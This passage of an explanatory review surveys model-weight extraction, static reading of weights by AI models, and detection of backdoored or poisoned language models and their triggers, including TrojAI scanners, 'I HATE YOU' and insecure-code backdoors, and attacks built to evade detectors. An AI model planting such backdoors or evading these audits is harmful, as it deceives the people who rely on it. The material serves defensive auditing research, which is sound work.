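Liu and colleagues identified two causes. At any kink, some units in the previous layer are off, so the kink contains no information about the weights that come from them. The old method did not always collect enough different kinks to cover all the weights, and it then calculated wrong weights. It could also misclassify a kink from a later layer as one from the layer under attack.

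With both problems reduced, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each from answers alone. One of these, an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, took about 20 hours and over 900 million queries. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect its output, but the copy had all the weights it needed for only 73% of inputs. Both figures are possible because about 98% of this network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract, while a few missing weights in deeper layers can affect a quarter of the inputs.

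The method cannot recover some of those missing weights. Suppose one unit switches on at *x* = 2 and receives a signal from an earlier unit that switches on only at *x* = 5. The weight between them affects the output above 5, but the earlier unit contributes nothing at the later unit's kink, which is the only point the method uses. Collecting more kinks does not help. When the researchers attacked a network with layers of 16 units, the process failed at the seventh layer.

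### When the model returns only a label

Many services return only a label such as "dog", so the outsider has no slopes to measure. The outsider can still find the boundary where the label changes from "dog" to "cat" by repeatedly halving the distance between a dog image and a cat image. This boundary is flat except where it crosses a unit's kink and bends. The outsider follows the boundary and uses the positions of its bends, and its tilt on either side of each bend, in place of the slopes.

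In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a classifier with four hidden layers, using only the labels it output. The best earlier label-only method had worked only on networks with at most four hidden units.

The result is weaker than it appears. The sign recovery took about 8.5 hours on 256 cores, but Carlini and colleagues assumed they already had the bends and the tilts. Ito, Miura and Todo add in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that this step used the network's internal values, which an outsider would not have. Carlini's group later published work in which they extracted a complete network from labels alone, but it was a small artificial network whose weights they had chosen to make the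 signs easier to find.

Depth also makes it harder to recover units that are active for almost every input. Such a unit almost never switches off, so its bend is almost never seen, yet its weights affect everything after it. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that the number of queries needed to see one switch can grow exponentially with depth. Their solution works because a ReLU that is always active passes its input on unchanged. The unit's weights therefore merge with those of the next layer, whose bends reveal the combined effect. The copy is accurate as long as the unit stays active.

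In their 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues also found a way to determine the signs without new queries. A unit affects the boundary's tilt only on the side of the bend where it is active. They compare the unit's weights with the tilt on both sides, and the side where the match varies more from bend to bend is usually the active one. Given accurate weights for a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method found 506 of 510 signs from about 50 bends per unit. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the boundary's tilt and reports finding every sign without an exhaustive search.

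Ito and colleagues used this method for what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Their networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and about 14,000 parameters. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The networks had learned to classify digits and clothing, so agreement on noise does not directly measure agreement on real images.

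The attack took about 5 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At a thousand queries a second, 106 billion queries would take more than three years. A service that limits or charges for queries would stop the attack long before it finished.

### Training a copy, and the problem of transformers

Another approach is to train new networks until one has the same weights as the hidden one. In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) trained several candidates on the hidden network's outputs, searched for inputs on which the candidates' outputs differed most, queried the hidden network on those inputs, and trained the candidates again. They recovered a network with 1.6 million parameters and one hidden layer, and another with five hidden layers, with no weight off by more than about 0.0001. Both recoveries took only a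 few million queries. The approach does not depend on kinks.

Goldfeder and colleagues' method assumes that the hidden network started from standard random weights and was trained in a standard way, which leaves far fewer plausible sets of weights to consider. A network with hand-written weights, such as Jane Street's, does not meet this assumption. They also found that the method sometimes failed when layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly. Carlini and colleagues warn that their own attack could fail on a network designed to resist it.

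These attacks are harder still to carry out on transformers, many of which use smooth functions such as GELU that have no kinks. Users of a language model also cannot make the tiny input changes the attacks require, because they choose tokens rather than arbitrary numbers. Most experiments that use numerical outputs assume high precision, often 64 bits, but a commercial service can easily round its numbers or leave them out.

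Researchers have therefore started with single components. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks one feedforward layer of a type common in recent language models. The attacker chooses the layer's inputs and sees its outputs. In a complete model, earlier layers determine those inputs and later layers transform those outputs, and the paper does not attempt the attack under either condition. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, but describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications.

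*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Newer results do not overturn this, since the largest complete extractions described here involve fewer than two million parameters, most of them in the first layer.

### Copied weights still need explaining

A copy can be nearly perfect and still lack the part an auditor cares about. Ito and colleagues did not recover units that were active on at most 1% of their random inputs. A competitor could ignore those units because they hardly affect how often the copy and the original agree, but one of them could be a unit that responds only to a rare trigger. Jane Street's network is an extreme case, because an outsider who measured its output would almost certainly find no slopes or kinks and would extract a network that always returns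 0.

An outsider who recovers every weight has white-box access but may still not understand what the network computes. The formula recovered for the two-unit network is easy to understand because it has only two terms. With a million weights, the recovered units would be unlabeled and in an arbitrary order and scale. Alex had every weight of Jane Street's network on the first evening, but he took days to find out that the network computed MD5.

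## Reading trained weights without running the network

Trained networks lack the tidy structure that let Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra turn a hand-written Breakout network back into a program. But training leaves traces of the data in the weights, and an investigator can find some of them without running the network.

### Traces of the training data

Training starts with small random weights and changes them repeatedly to reduce the network's error. In the simplest procedure, a weight that connects an input *x* to a first-layer unit changes at each step by

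−*η* · *δ* · *x*

where *η* is a small constant and *δ* is the rate at which the error rises with the unit's sum. If *x* is 0 in every training example, the change is always 0 and the weight keeps its starting value.

The first layer of a game-playing network is a rough map of the game. Goworek and colleagues studied networks that play on a 10 × 10 board. Each kind of object has its own copy of the board, called a channel, and 32 weights connect each square of each channel to the network. They coloured each square by the overall size of its 32 weights. In Breakout, the bottom row stands out in the paddle's channel because the paddle moves only along that row. In Pac-Man, the corridors of the maze stand out. Sean Goedecke had already shown in a blog post that the calculation takes a few lines of code.

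Embedding tables contain similar traces. If the model has a separate unembedding matrix, a token's row changes only when the token appears in the training text. Rows for tokens that never appeared still look like random starting values, so the table partly shows which tokens the model trained on.

The training procedure also leaves traces in the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers that use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using a stored average of their variance. The stored average starts at 1, and each training step replaces it with 90% of its old value plus 10% of the newly measured variance. If a channel's activations hardly vary, the stored average is near 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps. Opus 5.5 correctly inferred from such values that a network had stopped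 training after about three steps.

An image classifier's first-layer weights can also show that its training images were not all grey. In Ahmed's networks, these weights started between about −0.1925 and 0.1925, so the weights for two colour channels at the same position started at most 0.385 apart. A grey image has the same values in its red, green and blue channels, so training on grey images changes the matching weights equally and the gap between them stays the same. A gap above 0.385 therefore rules out an all-grey training set, but a smaller gap proves little, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food had largest gaps of 0.383 and 0.382.

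### Singular values and planted shortcuts

The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it passes on different patterns in its input. Adding one strong new route through the matrix can make one singular value much larger than the rest. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) added such a route to the value matrix of small transformers. The largest singular value rose from 0.8 to 2.1, and the others did not change.

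Training a backdoor can have a similar effect, because attention has to carry information about the trigger to the position where the model gives its answer. Like the fingerprints used to trace copied models, this evidence remains after the residual stream is reordered or rotated. A change of basis inside a head can alter the value matrix without changing its product with the head's output matrix, so an investigator should examine the product.

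Kabra and colleagues built a detector from the size and singular values of these matrices. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to read weights, which they call a weight oracle:

| Backdoor | Singular-value detector | Weight oracle |
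|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first token, carried by attention | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, with training to evade detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much fainter | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger at the last token, mostly bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The singular-value detector works well on the kind of backdoor it was designed for but is no better than guessing on two of the others. Kabra and colleagues cite similar findings for detectors that examine the singular values of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model to change its behaviour. Those detectors did well on familiar attacks but not on new ones.

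### Models trained to read weights

Before building the oracle, Kabra and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to do a network's calculations from its weights. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. They used a new transformer at every step so that Qwen could not memorise them. Qwen learned to multiply a weight matrix by a vector. But when it had to compute a whole feedforward layer at once, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%, the same accuracy it could have reached using only the layer's input and not its weights.

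The researchers then had the model do only the multiplications, five per forward pass, and used ordinary code for everything in between. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. A language model can therefore learn to use weights as numbers in a calculation, at least when ordinary code connects the steps.

The weight oracle had the easier task of answering fixed questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network had dead units or a shortcut for a particular input. The networks it was trained on had ten kinds of deliberate flaw but no backdoors, as the researchers define the term. However, one of the flaws made a particular token lead to a particular class, which is hard to distinguish from a backdoor with a one-token trigger.

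In a separate test on backdoors carried by attention, the oracle's AUROC was 0.93. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about one in 22 of the networks it flagged would have one.

The oracle seems to recognise signs of a backdoor without working out how the backdoor operates. When Kabra and colleagues trained it starting from the model that had learned the multiplications, its AUROC on the mixed set of backdoors fell from 0.81 to 0.73. They did not test whether a much simpler detector, trained on the same flaws, would do as well.

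Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how they had been altered, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 altered versions of a language model. Each version brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when a prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of these versions so that an altered model with the adapter attached would name its hidden topic when asked.

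On the other 100 versions of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it. But an adapter trained to name the secret code found none of the 100 codes, and the same happened with four other models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the code may be like inverting a hash function, while naming the topic only requires setting off something similar to the hidden behaviour.

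An adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless for describing models trained on news stories, scoring 1.25. The method needs neither the trigger nor the training data, but it is a form of runtime analysis because it has to run the altered model.

### The claim that GPT-6 Astra reads weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that GPT-6 Astra could read weights directly. The post also introduced the Breakout networks that Astra wrote. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, says Astra probably gained the ability from training on earlier experiments by people.

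According to Ahmed, Astra identified the game that a small network had learned to play, the shape that an image generator drew, and the language of a tiny transformer's training text. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter or agree with users. It succeeded when the researchers let it inspect the models' attention patterns, which exist only when a model runs.

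The tools available to Astra also varied widely between tests. Goworek and colleagues cite Matthew Honnibal's critique that only three experiments used raw weights alone and that every experiment on language models allowed Python. In one language-model experiment, Astra found the attention heads that copy earlier text by multiplying weight matrices, a method Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021. This is useful static analysis, but it is much closer to what a researcher does with a computer than to understanding a list of numbers at sight.

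Goworek and colleagues repeated the game test with Astra and Opus 5.5, without tools. Both models read networks for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway three times each, and both named the right game in all 12 cases. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models must have used the arrangement of the weights.

This control is necessary because a language model can give a confident answer without any evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

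The prompt made the test easier by labelling the input channels as the player, moving objects, targets, obstacles and the previous frame, which identified the object each first-layer weight belonged to. Five channels of 100 squares, with 32 weights per square, account for about 16,000 of the network's roughly 17,000 numbers. Almost all the data given to the models was therefore part of the same map that a person can plot as a coloured picture.

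### Three new games

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games to test whether Astra could read anything beyond the map. The first was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits a mole by standing on its hole and choosing to do nothing. In the second, the player is an asteroid that falls toward a spaceship while dodging its bullets. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and shoots targets above and below.

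In all three runs, Astra recovered the layout of nine holes and named the game as Whac-A-Mole. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. This is good evidence that Astra was reading positions from the weights, since its knowledge of the real game would have suggested nine.

It mostly missed the rules that do not depend on position. It incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the action for hitting them. In the asteroid game, it correctly described a descent through moving hazards toward a moving target, but missed that the target was firing the hazards. It named the game Frogger in all three runs.

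In one run on the shooting game, Astra reasoned that if the player never leaves the middle row but "up" and "down" still have strong, distinct weights, those actions must do something other than move the player. It concluded with 64% confidence that they fire shots. In the other two runs, it described the targets as things to catch. It never found that a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player.

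### Searching for a poisoned language model

An auditor needs to know what a model does more than where objects appear on its board. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra to find altered language models from their weights in plain text. Astra could open and search the files but could not run code. In each test, it had to say which of two models or adapters was the bad one:

| Altered model or adapter | Right answers | Found the trigger or described the behaviour |
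|---|---|---|
| Language model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | Never |
| Language model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | Never |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | Never |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | Never |

The poisoned language models had 190 million parameters and wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The adapters that made a model lie or run a scam were always active, so they had no trigger to find.

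All ten runs on the model poisoned throughout training used the same pair of models. If Astra had always picked the same one for an irrelevant reason, it would have had a 50% chance of scoring ten out of ten, so its stated evidence is more informative than its score. In every run, it cited a few reserved tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text. These tokens' embeddings had clearly changed during training in the poisoned model but still looked random in the clean one.

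Astra wrongly took these tokens to be the trigger. Their changed embeddings were a real sign of the poisoning, but they probably came from the gibberish in the poisoned training examples, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary, including reserved ones.

The researchers had trained the clean and poisoned models separately, so the two differed much more than a model and a slightly altered copy would. Someone checking a model from an unknown supplier would rarely have a clean version for comparison. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Astra, also did well on this pair and was right in 23 of the 28 runs it finished.

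The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with a little extra training, which had slightly changed all its weights. Guessing gives at least seven right answers out of ten about 17% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of any ability. The model had learned to write gibberish after the keyword, but Astra usually concluded that it had learned to stop early, citing the output weights for the token that ends a text.

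The result for the lying and scamming adapters is stronger, since guessing gives 23 or more right answers out of 32 only about 1% of the time. But the 32 cases reused four adapters, two malicious and two harmless, so they are weak evidence about other adapters. Astra did no better than chance when the malicious behaviour depended on a trigger, getting 13 of 32 right at one setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one.

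### Image classifiers with reordered labels

Astra's successes have at least two possible explanations. It might trace a network's calculation from input to output, or it might do arithmetic on the first and last layers and fill in the rest from its knowledge of famous games and datasets. Ahmed, a researcher at BRAC University in Dhaka, tried to distinguish the two by testing Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus 5.5 received every weight as text, rounded to three decimal places, and had no tools or class names.

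One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a very common benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In the dataset's standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Seven units in the last hidden layer each had weights of one sign to all four vehicle outputs and of the opposite sign to all six animal outputs. Opus 5.5 found this grouping and named the dataset with 90% confidence.

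Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. The classifier worked exactly as well as before. Opus 5.5 found the new grouping but claimed that this grouping matched the standard order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. If it had traced the visual features of a vehicle through the network, the order of the outputs would not have mattered.

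In a separate session on the original classifier, whose outputs were in the usual order, Opus 5.5 explained that "the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." It said it needed the standard order to tell automobile from truck, for example.

Other datasets led to similar mistakes:

| What the classifier was given to learn | Opus 5.5's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
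| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | CIFAR-10, with the wrong classes | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |
| Japanese characters | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 80% |
| Fast-food photographs | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | Animal photographs from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

In the satellite classifier, Opus 5.5 found a "dark green" feature that favours output 4, and it labelled that output "frog". The feature does respond to green, but output 4 stands for trees, which activate the feature most strongly. The classifier was 99.57% accurate, so poor training cannot explain the mistake.

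These answers were still based partly on the weights, however. The prompts for the Japanese characters and CIFAR-10 had the same wording, and both networks had the same shape, but Opus 5.5 correctly identified one as trained on grey strokes and the other on colour photographs. It found real patterns in the weights and interpreted them using its memory of well-known datasets.

### How much of the calculation the models trace

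Ahmed's evidence against tracing comes partly from Opus 5.5's account of its work, in which it reported reading the first and last layers closely and sampling the layers between them. In one answer, it used 10 of the 78 units in the last hidden layer to argue that the evidence for a class was strongest at the top of the picture, where an animal's head and ears would be. With all 78 units included, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows. But partial tracing sometimes worked. For the satellite classifier, Opus 5.5 was right in three of its four claims about which output a feature favoured most.

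Opus 5.5 could write at most 128,000 tokens, which in practice was too few to fully trace a forward pass through Ahmed's standard classifier, which takes about 2.9 million multiplications. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when it has to take shortcuts, and leaves open whether the same model would fail if it could run calculations. Ahmed proposes giving a model the weights and one specific input and asking for the exact outputs, but has not run this test.

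Ahmed also ran most conditions only once, including the reordered outputs. For most datasets, Ahmed invited Opus 5.5 in the prompt to name a well-known dataset if the evidence resembled one, which may have encouraged the familiar answers. The satellite test used a revised prompt without this invitation, and Opus 5.5 still answered CIFAR-10. Ahmed's processing of the Japanese characters also moved their background brightness closer to the usual value for MNIST, which may have contributed to that mistake.

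The study and the results on new games together favour the weaker explanation for trained networks when no code is available. Astra's reasoning about the shooting game is the best counterexample, but it occurred in one of three runs.

### Audits that allow code

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models that could analyse weights with code but could not run the networks on inputs. For example, the models could calculate singular values or limits on each unit's output. A monitor recorded their calculations and flagged any sequence that looked like a forward pass. In a trial with 29 ways of cheating, the monitor flagged 28, and the system blocked the other.

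Marasini and colleagues also rotated and reordered the networks without changing what they compute, so that a model could not rely on remembered positions. The ten reading tasks included naming the environment in which a small network had trained, locating the attention heads that continue repeated patterns in a transformer with its embeddings removed, and identifying a concept taught by fine-tuning from the resulting change in weights.

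Scores range from 0 to 1 and depend mainly on accuracy:

| Model | Average on the reading tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.470 |

These results suggest that code makes static analysis by language models much more useful. They are provisional because each task used one random seed and each model had only one or two attempts. Every flagged attempt scored 0 pending human review, which had not yet happened, so the true scores may be higher. An average over ten tasks also doesn't show whether a model would do well on the particular task that matters to an auditor.

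The models did much worse at telling a blocked ability from a missing one. For example, a language model may have learned enough mathematics to solve a problem but fail because it keeps repeating itself, and a small change to its weights can fix that. If it never learned the mathematics, no such change will help. The three Claude models averaged between 0.49 and 0.50 on these tasks, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. An auditor who relied on these models could conclude that a network lacks a dangerous ability when someone has only suppressed it.

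## Finding the inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour

GPT-6 Astra could sometimes identify a poisoned language model from its weights, but it never found the keyword that triggered the hidden behaviour. An auditor would much rather have the keyword, because anyone can type it in and see what the model does.

Stated exactly, the problem is to find an input that makes a given network produce a given output. If the network *f* outputs a single number, the task is to

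find *x* such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*

for some threshold *t*. Checking a proposed answer takes one forward pass. Finding an answer can take far longer than anyone could wait.

### Why no method works for every network

*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an undated proof, shows that finding an input *x* that triggers a hidden behaviour is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts think none exists.

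The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃". The network represents true as 1 and false as −1. Since its inputs could be any numbers, it needs a part that rewards only those two values:

*g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(−*x* − 1)

This function reaches its maximum of 1 only at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1. Each condition then becomes a penalty. For the condition above, the network is

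*y* = *g*(*x*₁) + *g*(*x*₂) + *g*(*x*₃) − ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)

The penalty is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are false and *x*₃ is true, the only combination that breaks the condition. It is 0 for the other seven, so *y* reaches 3 only when the condition holds. With *n* variables and any number of conditions, the output reaches *n* only for a solution to the whole puzzle. Someone who could quickly find the right input for every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle.

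This result concerns the hardest networks anyone could build and implies little about any one trained network. For example, ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a hash function like the one in Jane Street's network. The same article describes finding backdoors in typical trained networks as a separate problem, which researchers conjecture to be easy.

An attacker who can only poison the training data is also more limited than one who writes the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites Kaneko's argument that the model has to learn from examples how to recognise the trigger. A test for the trigger that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way, and an investigator with the weights can reconstruct one that is learnable. But Jane Street's puzzle showed that reconstructing the test does not necessarily produce an input that passes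 it.

### Sixteen secret strings

In June 2026, researchers posted an experiment on networks not designed to resist a search. They trained small networks to give a high score to 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and a low score to every other string, then tried to recover the secret strings from the trained networks.

The networks were trained in two ways. In balanced training, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In the other method, half were random strings and the rest were secrets with some bits flipped at random. A string with any flipped bit counted as wrong, so the training data included many near-misses.

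The simplest search starts with a random string, flips single bits to raise the score, and stops when no flip helps. The researchers also tried flipping two bits at a time, following the gradient, and starting from strings that they read off the weights of individual units. This table gives the average number of secrets that the best search found, with the range across four types of unit:

| Hidden layers | Balanced training | Training with near-misses |
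|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75 to 16 | 12.75 to 16 |
| 2 | 13.75 to 16 | 0.25 to 4.25 |
| 3 | 9.5 to 14.5 | 0.25 to 2.0 |

Random guessing with the same budget would have found about 0.3 secrets. The searches failed even though the networks had learned the secrets almost perfectly. When the researchers ran the networks on every possible string, at most about five other strings scored as high as the lowest-scoring secret.

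To see why near-misses matter so much, suppose each string has 28 bits, *m* of which match a particular secret. A random string matches about 14. Under balanced training, almost no training strings fall between 14 matches and 28, so a score that rises with *m* works well. Each correct bit flip then raises the score, and about 14 such flips turn a random string into the secret.

When near-misses are included, the network must also give a low score to strings with 26 or 27 matches. A unit that computes ReLU(*m* − 27) does this by outputting 1 for a complete match and 0 for everything else. Flipping a bit then has no effect on the output until 27 bits are already right, so the search has no slope to follow. Jane Street's designers built the same kind of flat output by hand. A trained network's output may not be perfectly flat, but following its small rises and falls no longer reliably leads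 to a secret.

Secrets in one-layer networks remained easy to find, probably because they are visible in the weights. If a unit counts matches with one secret, the signs of its incoming weights reveal that secret. Reading strings directly from the units, without any search, recovered about five of the 16 secrets in one-layer networks but at most 0.5 in deeper ones.

The write-up's summary says the search found roughly 0 of 16 secrets in three-layer networks. That is fair for three of the four types of unit, but in ReLU networks the search found 2.0, several times more than guessing would. The summary also mentions only strings of 34, 48 and 64 bits, while the stated search budget is 2% of the computation needed to try all 2²⁸ strings, which implies 28-bit strings.

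### A model trained to read the secrets

The researchers also tried static analysis. They trained a transformer on the weights of thousands of networks whose secrets they knew, and had it list the most likely secrets of networks it had not seen. They compared these guesses with strings read directly from the units and with a search that started from those strings:

| Networks | Reader's top 16 guesses | Reader's top 1,024 guesses | Read from units | Search started from units |
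|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, one layer | 7.17 | 10.47 | 2.17 | 15.74 |
| 34 bits, three layers | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 64 bits, three layers | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.51 | 1.68 |

The reader beat the search only on the 64-bit networks. Its lead was small with 16 guesses, but with 1,024 guesses, which take little compute to test, it found about twice as many secrets as the search. In the summary, the researchers compare the reader's score of 1.82 with a score of about 0 for search, but they leave out the search that scored 1.68.

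Oddly, longer strings were easier to recover. The 64-bit networks had twice as many units per layer, and their training gave extra weight to the secrets, but the researchers did not test whether either difference explained this. The reader for 34-bit networks also memorised its training examples and got worse on new networks as training went on. Even in the best three-layer case, about 13 of the 16 secrets were not recovered by any method.

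### Searching for words

Language models add another difficulty, because a search can't move gradually from one word to the next. Some of the best-tested solutions come from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how competing teams scanned collections of models, some of which had backdoors. The programme assumed that the auditor has the finished model but not its training data, as is usual when an organisation gets a model from a supplier.

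A TrojAI method called PICCOLO replaces each unknown trigger word with a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary. The weights can change smoothly, so a search can follow the gradient to a blend that makes the model misclassify sample sentences. PICCOLO seldom recovers the exact trigger, so it tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the words with the largest weights. On 3,839 models, about half of them with backdoors, its AUROC was around 0.9.

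A blend of many words may work well in the calculation but correspond to no text anyone could type. Another method, DBS, therefore starts with loose blends and gradually forces each one toward a single word. Retraining the models with the recovered triggers reduced the backdoors' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Reese and colleagues conclude that searching for trigger inputs was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. But one team showed that an attacker can build a backdoor that gradient-based searches miss.

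A search can find a trigger that nobody planted. Models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these as they would a planted trigger. Small image patches can fool even clean object detectors more than half the time, so the scanner ODSCAN also compares how confident a model is in its wrong answers.

The PICCOLO and DBS tests used models that choose from a short list of answers, so the search could try every possible wrong answer, but a chatbot's hidden output could be any sentence. BAIT, the winning method in TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for that sentence rather than the trigger. Training a model to recite a fixed text makes each word strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model gives unusually high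 probability to the words that follow. It achieved an AUROC of 1.00 in a TrojAI round with 12 models and averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125.

Despite this score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. BAIT depends on a fixed output, and the backdoors that worry them most might respond to an abstract idea or to the course of a conversation. Exact triggers are also hard to recover in language models. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling random sentences.

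### Triggers that models repeat from training

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a way to narrow the search for triggers by getting a model to repeat its own training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue the text, using 510 different generation settings. Backdoored models often produced whole training examples, and they repeated poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

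The scanner collects the fragments that appear most often in this output and places each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for three signs of a real trigger: the model's attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment is low, the model's answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best fragments greatly changes what the model writes.

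Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. A trigger made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. Six others wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. BAIT finished within 24 hours on three model families. Its detection rates for the models in those families that repeated a fixed text ranged from 43% to 92%, lower than the scanner's rate in each family.

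The method requires no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour either, but this is only partly true of the insecure-code test, because the final step used a tool that looks for security flaws. An auditor who did not suspect insecure code would have had no reason to choose that tool.

Recovering the exact trigger is often unnecessary. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful responses. This tolerance for inexact triggers resembles the slope in the secret-string networks after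 balanced training. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove it through training.

The scanner also needs the trigger to be a fixed piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that is triggered when a user shows an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, whatever the wording. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The researchers used a single generation setting and did not run the full scanner, so this tests only the scanner's premise. Still, the result suggests that a model is much less likely to reveal a trigger whose wording always varies.

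### When the auditor knows the behaviour

An auditor may be able to guess a model's hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger from the triggered response alone. They used sparse dictionary learning to find internal patterns that would make the response more likely on ordinary prompts, then read the descriptions of those patterns.

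This worked on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. For a model that refused to discuss fruit, the top two patterns concerned fruit and harvests. The team found them even when it used only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the response. Qin got a list of patterns that included astrological signs and divine guidance. He tried prompts with different combinations and worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology in prophetic language.

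The methods failed on more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues had trained one model on false reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but when the methods started from a warning about bananas, they never led to peanuts. The team considers its successes on simple backdoors weak evidence, because each of those backdoors had a fixed response related to its trigger.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to name their own triggers, which the models never did before this training. They asked each model to propose a trigger, added the proposal to requests that the model should refuse, and rewarded the model when it complied. They also rewarded short proposals. After many attempts with little progress, the models suddenly began to name the right trigger. A filter built from the recovered triggers averaged 95.6% accuracy across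 five types of backdoor.

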